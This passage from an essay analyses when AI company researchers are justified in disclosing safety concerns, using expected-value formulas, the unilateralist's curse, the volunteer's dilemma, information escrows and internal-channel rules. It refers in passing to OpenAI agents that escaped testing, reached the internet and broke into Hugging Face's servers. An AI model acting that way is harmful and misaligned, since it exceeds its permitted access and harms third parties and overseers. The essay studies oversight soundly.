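With *C* at 10 and *K* at 5, the results are:

| Harm (*L*) | Chance that disclosure prevents it (*e*) | Probability needed to justify disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 15/60 = 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 15/15 = 100% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 15/510 = about 3% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much. A researcher can be right to disclose a concern that is probably false. In the first row, a concern with a 70 percent chance of being mistaken would still justify disclosure. In the second row, the outsider is so unlikely to prevent the harm that even a researcher who was certain would only break even by disclosing. A researcher who spends months gathering proof may therefore be neglecting a more important question, which is what the recipient could do with it.

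A more careful disclosure also needs less evidence. If the tester reduced *C* from 10 to 2 by reporting only the facts and the doubts about them, the threshold in the first row would fall from 25 percent to about 13 percent.

The formula counts a broken promise as one harm among others, so someone who thinks the promise rules out disclosure altogether will reject it. It can also undervalue honesty. If a system card is false but the model is harmless, *L* is almost zero unless the researcher counts the harm done when people can no longer trust system cards, which is hard to quantify. Researchers may also choose numbers that flatter themselves, particularly for the effect of their own disclosure. A sensible precaution is to write down the estimates before calculating the answer and, if possible without revealing secrets, to have someone with less at stake review them.

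### Applying it to the biological-weapons test

Suppose the figures in the first row fit the tester's situation, so the threshold is 25 percent. Before running the test, the tester thought there was a 5 percent chance that the model was this dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. After allowing for the chance of a faulty set-up, the tester judges that three alarming runs out of ten would be eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27 or about 30 percent, which narrowly favors disclosure.

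The tester should not multiply by a separate factor for each of the three runs, because if the manager is right about the fault, one mistake could have produced all three results, and they would count as a single piece of evidence.

Suppose someone corrects the alleged fault and repeats the test, and the result is reassuring enough to halve the odds. The odds fall to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent, which is too low to justify disclosure. Rerunning the original set-up would have been much less informative, since the same fault could have produced the same false alarm.

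The starting estimate matters a great deal. If the manager had started at 2 percent instead of 5, the same eightfold evidence would have raised the estimate only to about 14 percent. A colleague who started at 10 percent would reach 47 percent. All three could be reasoning well, which is one way honest people at the same company can look at the same result and disagree about whether it is an emergency.

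Changes in *e* matter just as much. The threshold would be about 14 percent if a regulator had a 10 percent chance of preventing the harm, and 50 percent if it had a 2 percent chance. The tester's 30 percent lies between these thresholds, so it might be more useful to find out whether the regulator can delay a release than to keep arguing about the ten runs.

### The value of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that the tester must decide now. If there is time, repeating the test may be better than disclosing immediately, because it could prevent a false alarm. Suppose the repeat would give an alarming result 60 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is not. A reassuring result would halve the odds of danger, as before. An alarming result would triple them, raising the probability to about 56 percent.

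With the same *L*, *C* and *K*, disclosing immediately does about 2.8 units of good on average. Waiting for the repeat, and disclosing only if it is alarming, does about 5.9 units if *e* stays at 5 percent. But if the delay reduced *e* to 3 percent, because the release was then too close to stop, waiting would do only about 2.3 units, and disclosing immediately would be better.

Waiting for a result can't improve a decision that no possible result would change. When *L* is 10,000, the threshold is about 3 percent. The tester's estimate would still be 17 percent after a reassuring repeat, so waiting for the repeat would take time without changing the decision. A better reason to run it is that it might make the eventual warning more persuasive.

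The Hugging Face dates show the trade-off between time and evidence. An employee who reported the escapes on May 27 would have had more than six weeks before the attack, but little evidence beyond what one team had seen. An employee who waited until July 5 could have pointed to a server that agents had taken over, but would have had only six days left. Few outside bodies could understand such a report and stop a company's tests in that time. The better evidence would have strengthened an urgent warning to someone inside who could stop the tests that afternoon, but it did not necessarily make July 5 a better time to go outside.

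While a researcher waits, the company may also restrict access to the records, move the researcher to another team, or publish the disputed claim, after which it may be more reluctant to back down. It helps to decide in advance how long to wait and what result would settle the matter. Otherwise the researcher can easily keep asking for one more test, especially when disclosure could end their career.

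### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The threshold falls as *L* rises, and some AI researchers fear harms as large as human extinction. If *L* is a billion and the other figures match the first row, the threshold is about 3 in 10 million. Almost anyone at an AI company could believe that a given project has at least that chance of ending in catastrophe. The formula then seems to justify disclosing nearly anything, even if they can only imagine a disaster and have no other evidence for it.

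Philosophers call this sort of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed, though they disagree about how.

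One reply is that enormous stakes raise *C* too. If a model could cause a catastrophe, so could a mistaken disclosure, for instance by giving a careless competitor the lead or by wasting the one occasion on which officials would have paid attention. A researcher therefore needs to consider the catastrophes that disclosure might cause as well as those it might prevent. If *L* is a billion, setting *C* at a million raises the threshold to about 2 percent. The reply is weaker when the disclosure is confidential, narrow and unlikely to help a competitor, because it is then hard to see how a mistake could do so much damage.

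Another is that *e* depends on the evidence. An official who receives a hunch will probably do nothing. If a hunch has only a one-in-a-million chance of leading anyone to prevent the harm, the threshold returns to about 1.5 percent, even when *L* is a billion. This is also why De George's demand for convincing evidence belongs with his demand that publicity be likely to work, since weak evidence gives the researcher less reason to believe in the danger and everyone else less reason to act on it.

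A third reply is that very small probabilities are hard to estimate. A person can have good grounds for saying that something has a 30 percent chance rather than a 3 percent chance. But hardly anyone can say whether a new kind of AI disaster has a chance of one in a million or one in a billion, and the formula's result could depend on the difference. Some people would therefore ignore every probability below a fixed minimum. That rule is simple, but if the minimum were one in a thousand, a company could take a thousand independent risks just below it without any of them counting, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent.

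It seems better to set a minimum for the evidence than for the probability. Before breaking a confidence, a researcher should be able to point to something they observed, such as a test result, an escape or an altered document, that would have been less likely if there were no danger. An argument that anyone could make without such an observation does not meet this condition, however large the harm it describes, and a researcher can publish it without revealing any secrets. The tester meets the condition because ten recorded runs raised the estimate from 5 percent to 30. An OpenAI employee who had seen agents reach the internet in May would also meet it, even if they had thought an attack on another company was very unlikely.

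The same researcher may need much less evidence for a smaller step. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring staff to report a model's dangerous abilities to project leaders well before those abilities reach the level that would require the project to pause. The formula supports this. If asking the head of research for new runs has a *C* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, with *L* at 1,000 and *e* at 5 percent, the tester should ask as soon as the chance of danger passes about 3 percent. The tester therefore had reason to ask for careful testing before the first run, when the estimate was still 5 percent.

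## When several colleagues know the same thing

The calculation for the biological-weapons test assumed that only the tester could disclose the results. Suppose instead that four colleagues have also seen the same ten runs. Any of the five might reveal something that the others rightly thought should stay secret, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Or all five might think someone should report the danger, but each stay quiet hoping another will, which is known as the volunteer's dilemma.

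### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All want what is best overall, but each may misjudge the step's value. If each acts on their own estimate, whether the step is taken depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be further above the true value in a larger group. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

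One example from Bostrom and his co-authors is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at The Progressive, a magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake, but the magazine's decision alone overrode the judgment of four governments.

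Suppose that publishing the test records would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each person's estimate is −1 plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person publishes if their estimate is above zero.

1. An estimate is above zero only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 percent.
2. Each person therefore stays silent with a probability of about 84 percent.
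3. If the errors are independent, all *N* people stay silent with a probability of 0.84ᴺ, so the chance that someone publishes is 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

Each person in this example judges correctly 84 percent of the time, and nobody is selfish or unusually careless. The chance of publication is 16 percent with one person, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something. If five researchers agree to send a warning only when all of them sign it, the least worried one decides whether it is sent.

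### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analyzed a game in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for everyone but bears the burden alone. He connected it to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to help when others could.

Let *U* be the value each person places on having someone report the danger, including any concern for the public. Let *K* be what a person loses by reporting it, and suppose that *K* is smaller than *U*. Someone who alone knew of the danger would then always report it. In a group of *N* people who cannot coordinate, let *q* be the chance that each person stays silent.

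1. A person who reports gets *U* − *K* for certain.
2. A person who stays silent gets *U* unless the other *N* − 1 people are silent too, which has a probability of *q*ᴺ⁻¹. Silence is therefore worth *U*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹) on average.
3. In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own choice. People will mix the two options only if both are worth the same, so *U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹).
4. This simplifies to *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *K*/*U*, so *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).
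5. The chance that all *N* people stay silent is *q*ᴺ, or **(*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))**.

| People who know | Chance that each one reports, if *K* is a tenth of *U* | Chance that nobody reports, if *K* is a tenth of *U* | Chance that nobody reports, if *K* is half of *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% | 48% |

When the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody reports approaches 10 percent as the group grows. The last column may be more realistic for someone who expects to lose their job. In this equilibrium, people gain nothing on average by hoping that a colleague will act, because everyone's expected payoff is *U* − *K*, the same as if they always reported.

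The evidence supports only part of this prediction. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups but typically do not find that larger groups fail more often. People may be more willing to help than the game assumes. But the stakes in such experiments are usually far smaller than a career, so the results may be a poor guide to how a researcher who expects retaliation would act.

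The game also has equilibria in which one particular person volunteers and the rest do nothing, but Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot reach these without coordination. Five colleagues can solve the problem by agreeing on which of them will report. Volunteering anonymously is not enough by itself, because *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance of nobody acting still rises with the size of the group when only one volunteer has to do the job.

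### Which mistake is more likely

Posting the test transcripts online carries a high risk of the unilateralist's curse. Any of the five could do it in a minute, nobody could undo it, and the others would have no chance to correct a misjudgment.

The curse is weaker for a confidential report to someone who can check it. Suppose a regulator would recognize and drop 80 percent of mistaken reports. The chance that five people cause a harmful outcome then falls from 58 percent to about 12 percent. A mistaken report would still waste the regulator's time and might damage a manager's reputation, but most of the harm would be reversible. The volunteer's dilemma is the greater risk here, especially if all five agree that the regulator should know and whoever reports it could lose their job.

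Fear of retaliation reduces the number of mistaken disclosures, but it also deters good ones. A researcher who expects to be fired will not disclose if they think disclosure is only slightly better than silence. Leaking anonymously lowers the personal risk, which makes it less likely that everyone stays silent but more likely that the colleague who most overestimates the benefit of disclosure will act.

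### What colleagues' silence shows

The tester may wonder why none of the other four colleagues has objected if the three runs are so alarming. Whether their silence is reassuring depends on the reason for it.

After the ten runs, the tester put the chance that the model was dangerous at 30 percent. Suppose a colleague who felt free to speak would object 50 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were not. That colleague's silence would multiply the odds of danger by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If fear reduced those chances to 5 percent and 1 percent, silence would multiply the odds by only 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

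| Why four colleagues might be silent | Tester's estimate after their silence |
|---|---|
| Each checked the runs independently and felt free to object | 4% |
| All four relied on one person's check, and that person felt free to object | 19% |
| Each checked the runs independently but was afraid to object | 27% |

The inputs are invented, but they show that the number of silent colleagues matters little if those colleagues are afraid or all depend on the same source. If four people accepted the manager's explanation without looking at the runs, their agreement is almost no additional evidence that the explanation is right.

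Some colleagues may not know about the problem. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz recalled a former OpenAI employee's account of "extreme secrecy", in which he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. A tester in such a company should find out which colleagues have seen the results before drawing conclusions from their silence.

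Shared financial interests can also keep people quiet. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Staff who own part of a company have a reason to avoid a scandal before such a sale. They may also find it easier to believe an alarming result was a mistake.

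People can stay at a company while sharing a critic's fears, as two Anthropic employees did when they publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon. Nolan reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern rises with seniority among AI developers' employees. An outsider who assumed from their staying that they thought the danger was small would have been wrong. We can't tell from their replies what their silent colleagues believed.

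Even open hostility to a whistleblower may be weak evidence of whether the warning is right. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of staff in the UK's National Health Service who can join a campaign against a whistleblower. In the model, their decision depends partly on how likely they think the campaign is to succeed, which they judge from signs such as management's commitment to it and how much outside protection the whistleblower has. A colleague could therefore join in while privately believing the warning.

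### The principle of conformity

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They could share their information, allow for the curse in their own estimates, or defer to the group's decision even if they still disagree with it.

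Someone who cannot consult the others can still set a higher bar for disclosing. In one version of the model, good and bad initiatives are equally common, and the best policy is to act only if one's estimate of the initiative's value is above 0.54 in a group of two or above 1 in a group of four. With four people, the higher bar reduces the chance that someone makes a disclosure worth −1 from about 50 percent to 9 percent, and the chance that someone makes one worth +1 is still 94 percent.

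A researcher could also imagine a vote among everyone able to disclose, and act only if a majority would approve. The authors raise a difficult case for this rule. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decisions about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so he would have lost an imagined vote. The authors reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted him to go ahead. But including outsiders also gives a researcher a lot of freedom to choose voters who agree with them.

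*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a broader objection from history. It notes that even the proponents concede that the principle might not have improved matters if people had always followed it. Many advances began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. The proponents answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independent action.

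*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform enough, without realizing it, to offset the unilateralist's curse. A deliberate rule to conform could then make them too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle of conformity would do harm in a group that is already biased against acting alone, and an AI company whose staff fear retaliation may well be such a group.

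The principle also works badly if the whole group shares a bias. Suppose a disclosure is truly worth +1, but everyone's financial interest lowers their estimate by 2. Their estimates would then center on −1, as in the original example. A majority of five colleagues would support the disclosure only 3 percent of the time, but at least one of the five would make it 58 percent of the time. The freedom to act alone, which causes the curse when errors are random, would here protect the public from a shared error.

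A researcher therefore has good reason to follow the principle before doing something irreversible, such as publishing test transcripts. The principle is a much weaker reason to withhold a confidential report from a competent body, particularly if the colleagues whose judgment would prevail all depend on the same employer.

### Pooling judgments

Asking colleagues what they think is better than guessing from their silence. The table shows how different rules would perform for five people with independent, unbiased errors.

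| Rule for disclosing | Chance of disclosure if it is worth −1 | Chance of disclosure if it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
| At least two must favor it | 18% | Over 99% |
| A majority must favor it | 3% | 97% |
| The average estimate must be positive | 1% | 99% |

Pooling the colleagues' estimates prevents most harmful disclosures and almost none of the good ones, but this depends on their errors being independent. If all five colleagues rely on the same faulty run, they will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging will not remove it.

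The tester should therefore ask colleagues separately, before sharing their own view. Each colleague could write down how likely they think it is that the three runs were sound, and why. If they all have permission to see the results, asking them doesn't breach confidentiality. They could then compare reasons, and the most useful disagreement might be over a fact that someone can check. The main drawback for the tester is that a company looking for the source of a later disclosure would know whom to suspect.

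If the group concludes that someone should report the danger, it still has to decide who. Signing one report together is usually better than choosing one person, because it shares the risk and makes it harder for the company to portray the concern as one employee's grudge.

Staff can also pool their judgments in public on policy questions, as they did in the open letter calling for slower AI development. Signing it was safer than objecting alone and did not require revealing secrets. But people who sign a public letter may be influenced by the names already on it, and their agreement about the pace of AI would not show whether three particular runs were faulty.

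### Asking an outside expert

Sometimes nobody inside the company is both knowledgeable and safe to ask. Labenz was in a similar position in late 2022, when he was an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 and thought the company's safety measures were ineffective. He consulted friends in AI safety and then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. Afterward, OpenAI dropped him from the testing program.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a service called Third Opinion in late 2024 for people who are unsure whether their concern is justified. As AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains, it works as follows:

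1. The researcher writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify them or their employer.
2. They submit it through Tor, a network that conceals who is connecting, and log back in to look for replies.
3. AIWI helps them improve the question and choose independent experts.
4. The experts agree to confidentiality terms before seeing the question. AIWI then passes answers and follow-up questions between them and the researcher.
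5. The researcher decides what to do next. AIWI can refer them to an organization that offers legally privileged advice, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

The tester could ask an expert, "If only some runs of a dangerous-capability test cross a threshold, how can you tell whether those runs were faulty?" The expert could suggest checks the tester had not thought of, but would need to see the runs to say whether they were sound.

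The experts' answers might also come too late. In AIWI's example, they take three weeks to collect, but the tester's company plans to release the model in two. AIWI offers to try to go faster in urgent cases, but it doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. AI safety is a small field, so even a carefully worded question might let an expert guess which company it came from.

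AIWI was still offering Third Opinion in mid-2026, according to its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, and would also help people find lawyers and money for legal costs. Some evidence suggests that people need the service. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told The Cognitive Revolution that about half of the AI company insiders in AIWI's survey had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and that over 90 percent could not name a whistleblower support organization. AIWI recruited many of these people through its own network, so they may not be typical. AIWI has not published figures on its website for how many people have used Third Opinion or whether the answers changed what they did.

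### Information escrows

A researcher may be sure enough to report a concern but unwilling to be the first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a solution, developed mainly for sexual harassment complaints. A person gives an allegation to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until a set number of other people have made matching allegations. The intermediary then sends all the allegations to the authorities together.

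This reduces the risk of going first, which keeps people silent in the volunteer's dilemma. It also makes the unilateralist's curse less likely, because one person's mistake is no longer enough to trigger a disclosure. Since nobody knows whether anyone else has made an allegation, matching accounts are less likely to be copies of each other. They may still not be independent evidence, for example if two testers describe the same faulty runs.

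The disadvantage is that an allegation with no match may never be released. Suppose five people know about a danger and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 67 percent, but the chance that at least two do is only 26 percent. An escrow that required two matching reports would have to double each person's chance of reporting, to about 40 percent, to reveal the danger as often as direct reporting would. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let people stop waiting and complain directly at any time. They think escrows work best when people are reporting too little and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

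Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, runs an escrow for technology workers called the Safe. ASML, the Harvard lab that designed the Safe's infrastructure, says the system can confirm where someone works while revealing as little else about them as possible. According to Psst's 2026 user instructions, it encrypts each deposit and the person's contact details, and asks a few questions to help its legal team decide whether to decrypt them. If a deposit matches another, the person can get privileged legal advice, and Psst may take the story to a journalist it trusts, according to the journalism magazine CJR.

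A depositor still has to trust Psst's staff. TIME reported that Psst's legal director, Jennifer Gibson, had described a possible version in which a secure language model would match deposits, and no human would read one unless it had a match. Psst is also small. In 2025 it had five employees and a network of outside lawyers, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

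There is little public evidence of how well the Safe works. Psst's updates include press coverage but not the number of deposits it has received or matched. ASML quotes Ed Pierson, who blew the whistle on problems with Boeing's 737 MAX, as saying that a collective approach using the Safe could "potentially" have saved lives. Pierson is on Psst's board, and he was describing a hypothetical case rather than one the Safe had handled.

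An escrow suits a problem that many people have seen and that will continue for months, such as a company's habit of leaving bad results out of its system cards. It suits the tester less well, because only five people know about the runs and the model comes out in two weeks. If the tester uses one anyway, they should choose a date before the release to stop waiting for a match.

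## Trying internal channels first

Before taking the disputed biological-weapons results outside the company, the tester could still ask the head of research, a hotline or the board for new test runs. Most professional rules for engineers, lawyers, doctors and accountants call for some step like this first. An AI researcher who accepts that standard still has to decide how far up the company to go and how long to wait for an answer.

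### Why start inside

Others at the company may know something the researcher does not. Another team may have built a filter that blocks the dangerous answers, or executives may already have asked a government institute to repeat the test. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends ordinary discussion for most safety concerns because judging them "can be a high context endeavor." Sometimes the leaders lack the information, as OpenAI's incident-response leaders did shortly before the Hugging Face break-in.

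People inside can also act fastest. A head of research can postpone a release in an afternoon, whereas a regulator would first have to understand the results and confirm that it had the power to intervene.

An internal report also keeps the results among people who already have permission to see them, so the tester breaks no promise of confidentiality and reveals nothing to a rival or an attacker. If the manager turns out to be right about the fault, the tester has no public accusation to retract.

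These advantages make internal channels worth trying even when the chance of success is small. With the figures used earlier for the tester, sending the results to a regulator does about 2.8 units of good on average. Asking the head of research for new runs has far smaller downsides, so it needs only a 1.3 percent chance of preventing the harm to do as much good. If the answer is no, the tester can still go outside, unless the company would respond by deleting the records or the model would come out while the tester waited. The case for skipping internal channels therefore depends on whether they have any real chance of working and whether trying them would spoil a later disclosure.

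### What counts as exhausting internal channels

Read literally, De George's rule would require the tester to go to every manager, committee and hotline in turn. A company could then delay a warning indefinitely by adding committees. A more workable rule is that a researcher has exhausted internal channels when someone with the power to fix the problem has received the concern and the evidence but has not dealt with it within a reasonable time. A refusal can count as dealing with it if the reason given accounts for the evidence, for example if the head of research shows the tester a log proving that the scoring failed in all three runs.

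Whether a researcher needs to take the concern to the board depends on how much time there is and where they would go next. The board can overrule executives, so a researcher with months to spare should normally try it, especially before going to the press. But if the board next meets after the release, it is enough to write to its members and give them a deadline. A board may also have less power in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly over his leadership and communication, particularly about AI safety. He returned after a chaotic week that included a mass employee revolt (Fortune, 2025).

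A researcher can work out how long to wait by counting back from the date the harm is expected. If the model comes out in 14 days and a regulator would need 7 to act, the researcher can give the company at most 7. For a problem with no such date, like a habit of leaving bad results out of system cards, a month or two may be fair. A company that has scheduled new runs deserves more time than one that only says it is looking into the matter. The researcher should put the concern and the date in writing, because people may later disagree about who knew what.

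### Five exceptions

When harm is imminent, a researcher can go outside the company without waiting for an answer, but may still need to tell the company. Anyone who had seen OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face should have phoned OpenAI's security staff at once, because they could switch the agents off. Phoning Hugging Face as well would have been justified, because its staff could protect their servers in the meantime. This exception requires evidence about timing, such as a release date or a log of an attack in progress, and a reason to think that nobody inside will act soon enough. A general belief that AI will soon be dangerous is not enough.

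Leaders are implicated if they helped to cause or hide the problem they would be judging. A manager is implicated if they admit in a message that the three runs were sound and still order their removal, but not if they honestly interpret the runs differently. The tester should usually bypass an implicated manager rather than the whole company. The exception applies fully only when the evidence implicates everyone who could act, or when those people would give the review to someone with a conflict of interest. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman about its accounts. Enron gave the review to its regular law firm, which had worked on some of the deals in question and agreed not to second-guess the accounting. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

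A researcher who fears that the company will destroy evidence needs to show more than its ability to do so. An order to delete files, like the order to destroy the therapist's notes in the *Tarasoff* case, would be good evidence. So would records that vanished after an earlier complaint. But companies also routinely delete logs for innocent reasons. At least one developer told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it keeps records of internal model use for at least 30 days, and a slow investigation could easily take longer than that. To prevent routine deletion, the tester could ask the legal department to preserve the ten runs. If the only people who could preserve them were the ones suspected of hiding them, the tester would have a good reason to go to a regulator first.

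A researcher who is likely to face retaliation has reason to choose a safer recipient, inside or outside the company. An anonymous hotline may be safe enough when hundreds of people know about the problem, but it would do little to protect the tester, because only five people have seen the runs. Nobody can prove in advance that a company will retaliate, but the best evidence is how it treated the last few people who raised similar concerns, along with any threats in its contracts or from managers. The risk to the researcher does not strengthen the evidence of danger, so it is a much better reason for a confidential report to a regulator than for a public post.

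Futility is the easiest exception to abuse, because almost everyone who loses an argument at work thinks trying again would be pointless. One refusal from a manager is not enough to show futility. Better evidence would be that the person with final authority had read the results and closed the matter without addressing them, or that the company had ignored several similar reports. The exception often applies to dangers that are legal, because executives who have knowingly accepted a risk the researcher considers too high learn nothing new from hearing about it again. But the dispute is then mostly about policy, and losing it does not by itself justify revealing secrets.

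### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have a well-tested way to stop companies from ignoring a warning. In coordinated disclosure, they tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and set a date for publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed on such reports for decades, normally allows 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details so users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero shortens the deadline to 7 days.

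A fixed deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and it does not look like a personal threat because the same deadline applies to everyone. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details. An AI researcher could similarly tell a regulator that a company had an unresolved dispute over a biological-weapons test, without sending the results.

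The rest of the method transfers less well. Security researchers mostly study other companies' products and have made those companies no promises. A software flaw can usually be fixed, but instructions for making a virus more dangerous would be as harmful on day 90 as on day 1. The tester's deadline should therefore end in a confidential report, not in publication. A company could also set the deadline itself, so that nobody has to threaten their employer. Any dispute over a dangerous-capability test would go to an outside evaluator if staff had not settled it within, say, five days.

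### Differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with one of its established positions. They normally discuss the disagreement with a supervisor first. If that fails, they can file a differing professional opinion, which works roughly as follows:

1. The employee describes in writing the position they dispute, their reasons, and what could happen if the agency does not change it.
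2. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, including one whom the employee has proposed.
3. The panel examines the evidence and makes recommendations.
4. The manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
5. The employee can appeal to a more senior official.

The agency publishes a summary of the outcome, and the employee can ask the agency to release the file. A separate procedure lets staff decline to agree to a draft document and attach their reasons. That would suit the tester well, because the system card is still a draft.

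The process can be slow. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, filed an opinion in July 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The plant kept running while the NRC considered his case. The NRC aims to decide such cases within a few months, but it did not reject his final appeal until September 2014, after the Associated Press had reported the dispute.

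A developer could move faster, since three people could probably examine ten test runs in a few days. It would be harder to find three people with nothing to gain from the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that seven of twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The NRC's panel members are employees too, but the agency does not earn money by approving a plant.

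### Evidence on internal reporting

The best-known large study of internal reporting is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, by the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch (2020). It uses hotline records from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting systems for employers. The data covers nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US companies, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Companies with more internal reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them.

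*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. The study measured how actively each company's staff used its internal reporting system, partly by the number of reports. When two companies were one standard deviation apart, which is a typical gap between a company and the average, the more active one had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 percent and 20.4 percent. More active use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

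Companies with more reports had fewer problems, which suggests that reports help managers fix problems early but does not prove it. The companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable, and large companies with weaker governance used theirs less. Well-run companies might simply be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. Stubben and Welch also never saw the text of the reports, which covered matters such as harassment, theft and accounting. A company can act on a report of theft much more easily than on one that could delay its most important product, and a danger that breaks no law might not lead to a lawsuit until it has hurt someone.

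In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, compliance officers described leadership teams whose goal was to receive no reports, which is easy to achieve by not telling staff about the hotline. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) counted 2.37 million reports in 2025 from organizations with about 77 million employees, or roughly 3 per 100 employees. The total was a record, but the typical case took longer to resolve than before. NAVEX sells reporting systems, and employers that buy them may take reports more seriously than others do.

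Internal reporting can also expose people to retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that 75 percent of the agency's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had gone to their employer first, as had the people in 95 percent of the retaliation cases it documented. The two figures describe different groups, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. The real ratio could be quite different, though some gap is likely because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The SEC's figures also leave out people who had no reason to contact the agency because their employers fixed the problem.

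The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. This advice is meant to protect the insider, but following it could deny a company the chance to fix a simple mistake. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers a better compromise by recommending that insiders see an independent lawyer before reporting a high-stakes concern internally.

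Evidence from AI companies is thinner. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the system. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI, which campaigns for better channels, gives no percentages for these findings, so they show that some staff are afraid but not how many.

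A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the media. Journalists rarely hear from people whose concerns were resolved through official channels, but the pattern is still evidence that most sources don't go to the press on impulse.

### The Right to Warn letter

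The insiders who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 offered to use a proper channel first if companies would build one. Seven of the 13 gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested financial benefits because of such criticism.
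2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise risks with the same bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
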